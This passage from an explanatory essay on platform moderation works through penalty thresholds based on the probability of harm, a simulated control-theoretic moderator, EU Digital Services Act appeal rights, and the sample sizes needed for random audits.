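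A platform can choose between two penalties by putting the differences between them into the same formula. With the invented values below, demoting an account instead of neutralising its signal prevents 3 more units of harm but does 4.5 more units of harm to an honest user. Demotion is therefore better only if p exceeds 4.5/(3 + 4.5), or 60%.

| Response | Harm prevented if the account is harmful | Cost if the account is honest | Best response when p is |
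|---|---:|---:|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | below 11% |
| Neutralise | 4 | 0.5 | 11% to 60% |
| Demote | 7 | 5 | 60% to 95% |
| Ban | 10 | 60 | above 95% |

In the earlier example of a million accounts, 31% of the accounts the rule flagged at launch were harmful. On these values, the platform should neutralise the signal, as Google has aimed to do with spam links since 2016. After the manipulators adapted and the platform tightened the rule, only 7% of flagged accounts were harmful, and the platform would have done better to leave them alone.

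Under this calculation, a proxy alone will seldom justify a ban, though a finding of harm can, as with the fake film trailers on YouTube. A classifier's confidence score is not the same as p, because the model learned its scores from older data. If manipulators have since stopped showing the sign, an account that scores 0.95 may be much less than 95% likely to be harmful.

The right threshold also depends on how serious the harm is. If the harm in the table were ten times as great and the burden on honest users stayed the same, banning would become better than demoting at about 65%. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) builds a related principle into a simulated moderator. The paper defines a range of severity for which each action is proportionate, and penalises the moderator by the square of the distance between a post's severity and that range.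 If bans were meant for posts with a severity between 0.8 and 1, the penalty would be 0.01 for banning somebody over a post at 0.7 and 0.09 over a post at 0.5.

Tessa and colleagues' moderator repeatedly measures properties of the platform, such as harmful content and user activity, predicts the effects of possible actions, and acts. It met its combined goals better than the alternatives in two simulated scenarios, used severe penalties more selectively, and helped the platform recover after a surge of harmful content. But they match penalties to the severity of a violation, not to the strength of the evidence. A platform has to consider both, since it may be certain about a trivial offence or unsure about a serious one.

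Neutralising paid links is a milder penalty than demotion, and in the earlier example it deterred buyers less. A platform can recover some of the deterrence by adding a harsh penalty for proven cases. Suppose Google, in that example, detects and neutralises 60% of spam links. A buyer then gains 9 points on average. If Google also finds proof of payment in a quarter of all cases and deducts 40 points for it, the buyer loses 1 point on average. A rival still cannot profit from planting links unless they can also fake the proof.

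Even harsh penalties such as bans deter little when users can easily open new accounts. Tessa and colleagues summarise studies of real bans, in which many users left or became less toxic, while smaller groups became more toxic for a time. Bans on whole communities reduced harm or participation but sometimes moved the behaviour elsewhere.

### Notice and appeal

Even a well-chosen threshold will produce some false positives. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to contest them. Platforms must give reasons when they demote or remove a post, suspend an account or stop payments. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone.

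Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The ruling does not bind the platform, so the creator of Chase Car could win such a case and still, by his account, not get the channel back.

These rights have gaps where proxy penalties are common. The duty to give reasons does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform that mistakes an honest user for a spammer may believe it owes them no explanation. The complaint rules apply to online platforms that host users' content, so they may not help the owner of a website that Google Search demotes. The Act addresses planted reports by requiring platforms to stop processing, for a time, reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. An organised group could avoid suspension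 by having each member report only occasionally.

Platforms and dispute bodies publish how often appeals succeed. This rate doesn't measure the share of all penalties that were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those penalised. Suppose a platform issues 1,000,000 penalties, of which 100,000 are wrong, and decides every appeal correctly. The reversal rate then depends entirely on who appeals.

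| Who appeals | Wrong penalties appealed | Correct penalties appealed | Reversal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% of honest users, 1% of offenders | 20,000 | 9,000 | 69% |
| 5% of honest users, 30% of offenders | 5,000 | 270,000 | 2% |

The error rate is 10% in both rows, so a low reversal rate could mean that spammers appeal automatically while honest users give up. Cases that reach an outside body are even less typical, because the user has to know the body exists and make the effort to use it. If a body rules for the user whenever a platform fails to hand over the disputed post, its reversal rate will also include cases in which the body never judged the post.

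Appeals also provide little information about false negatives. Under the Act, someone who reported a post can challenge a decision to leave it up, but nobody can challenge the platform's treatment of harmful posts that no one reported.

### Random audits

A platform can estimate both kinds of error by drawing a random sample of all items, penalised or not, and having people label each one for harm. The labellers should not know which items the platform penalised, and should judge the underlying harm, not just whether the item broke a rule.

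Estimating false positives is fairly cheap. If about 10% of penalties are wrong, a random sample of roughly 860 penalised items will usually give the error rate to within 2 percentage points. Estimating the share of harmful items that the platform misses is much more expensive, because the sample has to contain enough harmful items. If s is that share and d is the margin of error, the number of harmful items needed for a 95% confidence interval is about

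3.84 × s(1 − s)/d²

If the platform misses half of the harmful items, estimating that share with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 96 harmful items, and a margin of 5 points requires 384. Dividing these counts by the base rate gives the total sample size.

| Base rate | Sample for a margin of 10 points | Sample for a margin of 5 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 960 | 3,840 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
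| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 3,840,000 |

At thirty seconds per item, labelling 96,000 items takes 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour shifts. A large platform can pay for that work, but a small one may not be able to. Thirty seconds is also too short for many difficult cases.

A platform can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and correcting its estimates for the uneven sampling. In the example of a million accounts, the rule at launch missed 1,000 manipulators among 971,200 unpenalised accounts. A simple random sample of 10,000 unpenalised accounts would include about 10 of these manipulators. Suppose that 800 of them are among the 50,000 most suspicious unpenalised accounts. If the platform samples 5,000 accounts from that group and 5,000 from the rest, it will find about 81. It must still sample the rest, because manipulators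 who have learned to hide the sign will be there.

A platform could test whether a penalty has made matters worse, which one audit cannot show, by randomly exempting a small share of flagged accounts and following both groups. If the penalised operators move to new accounts and the exempt ones do not, the penalty is displacing the abuse. The exempt accounts will cause some harm during the test, so a platform should not run it on threats or child abuse. It could reasonably do so for repetitive videos or fast replies, which are weak evidence of harm and where a mistaken exemption does little harm to viewers.
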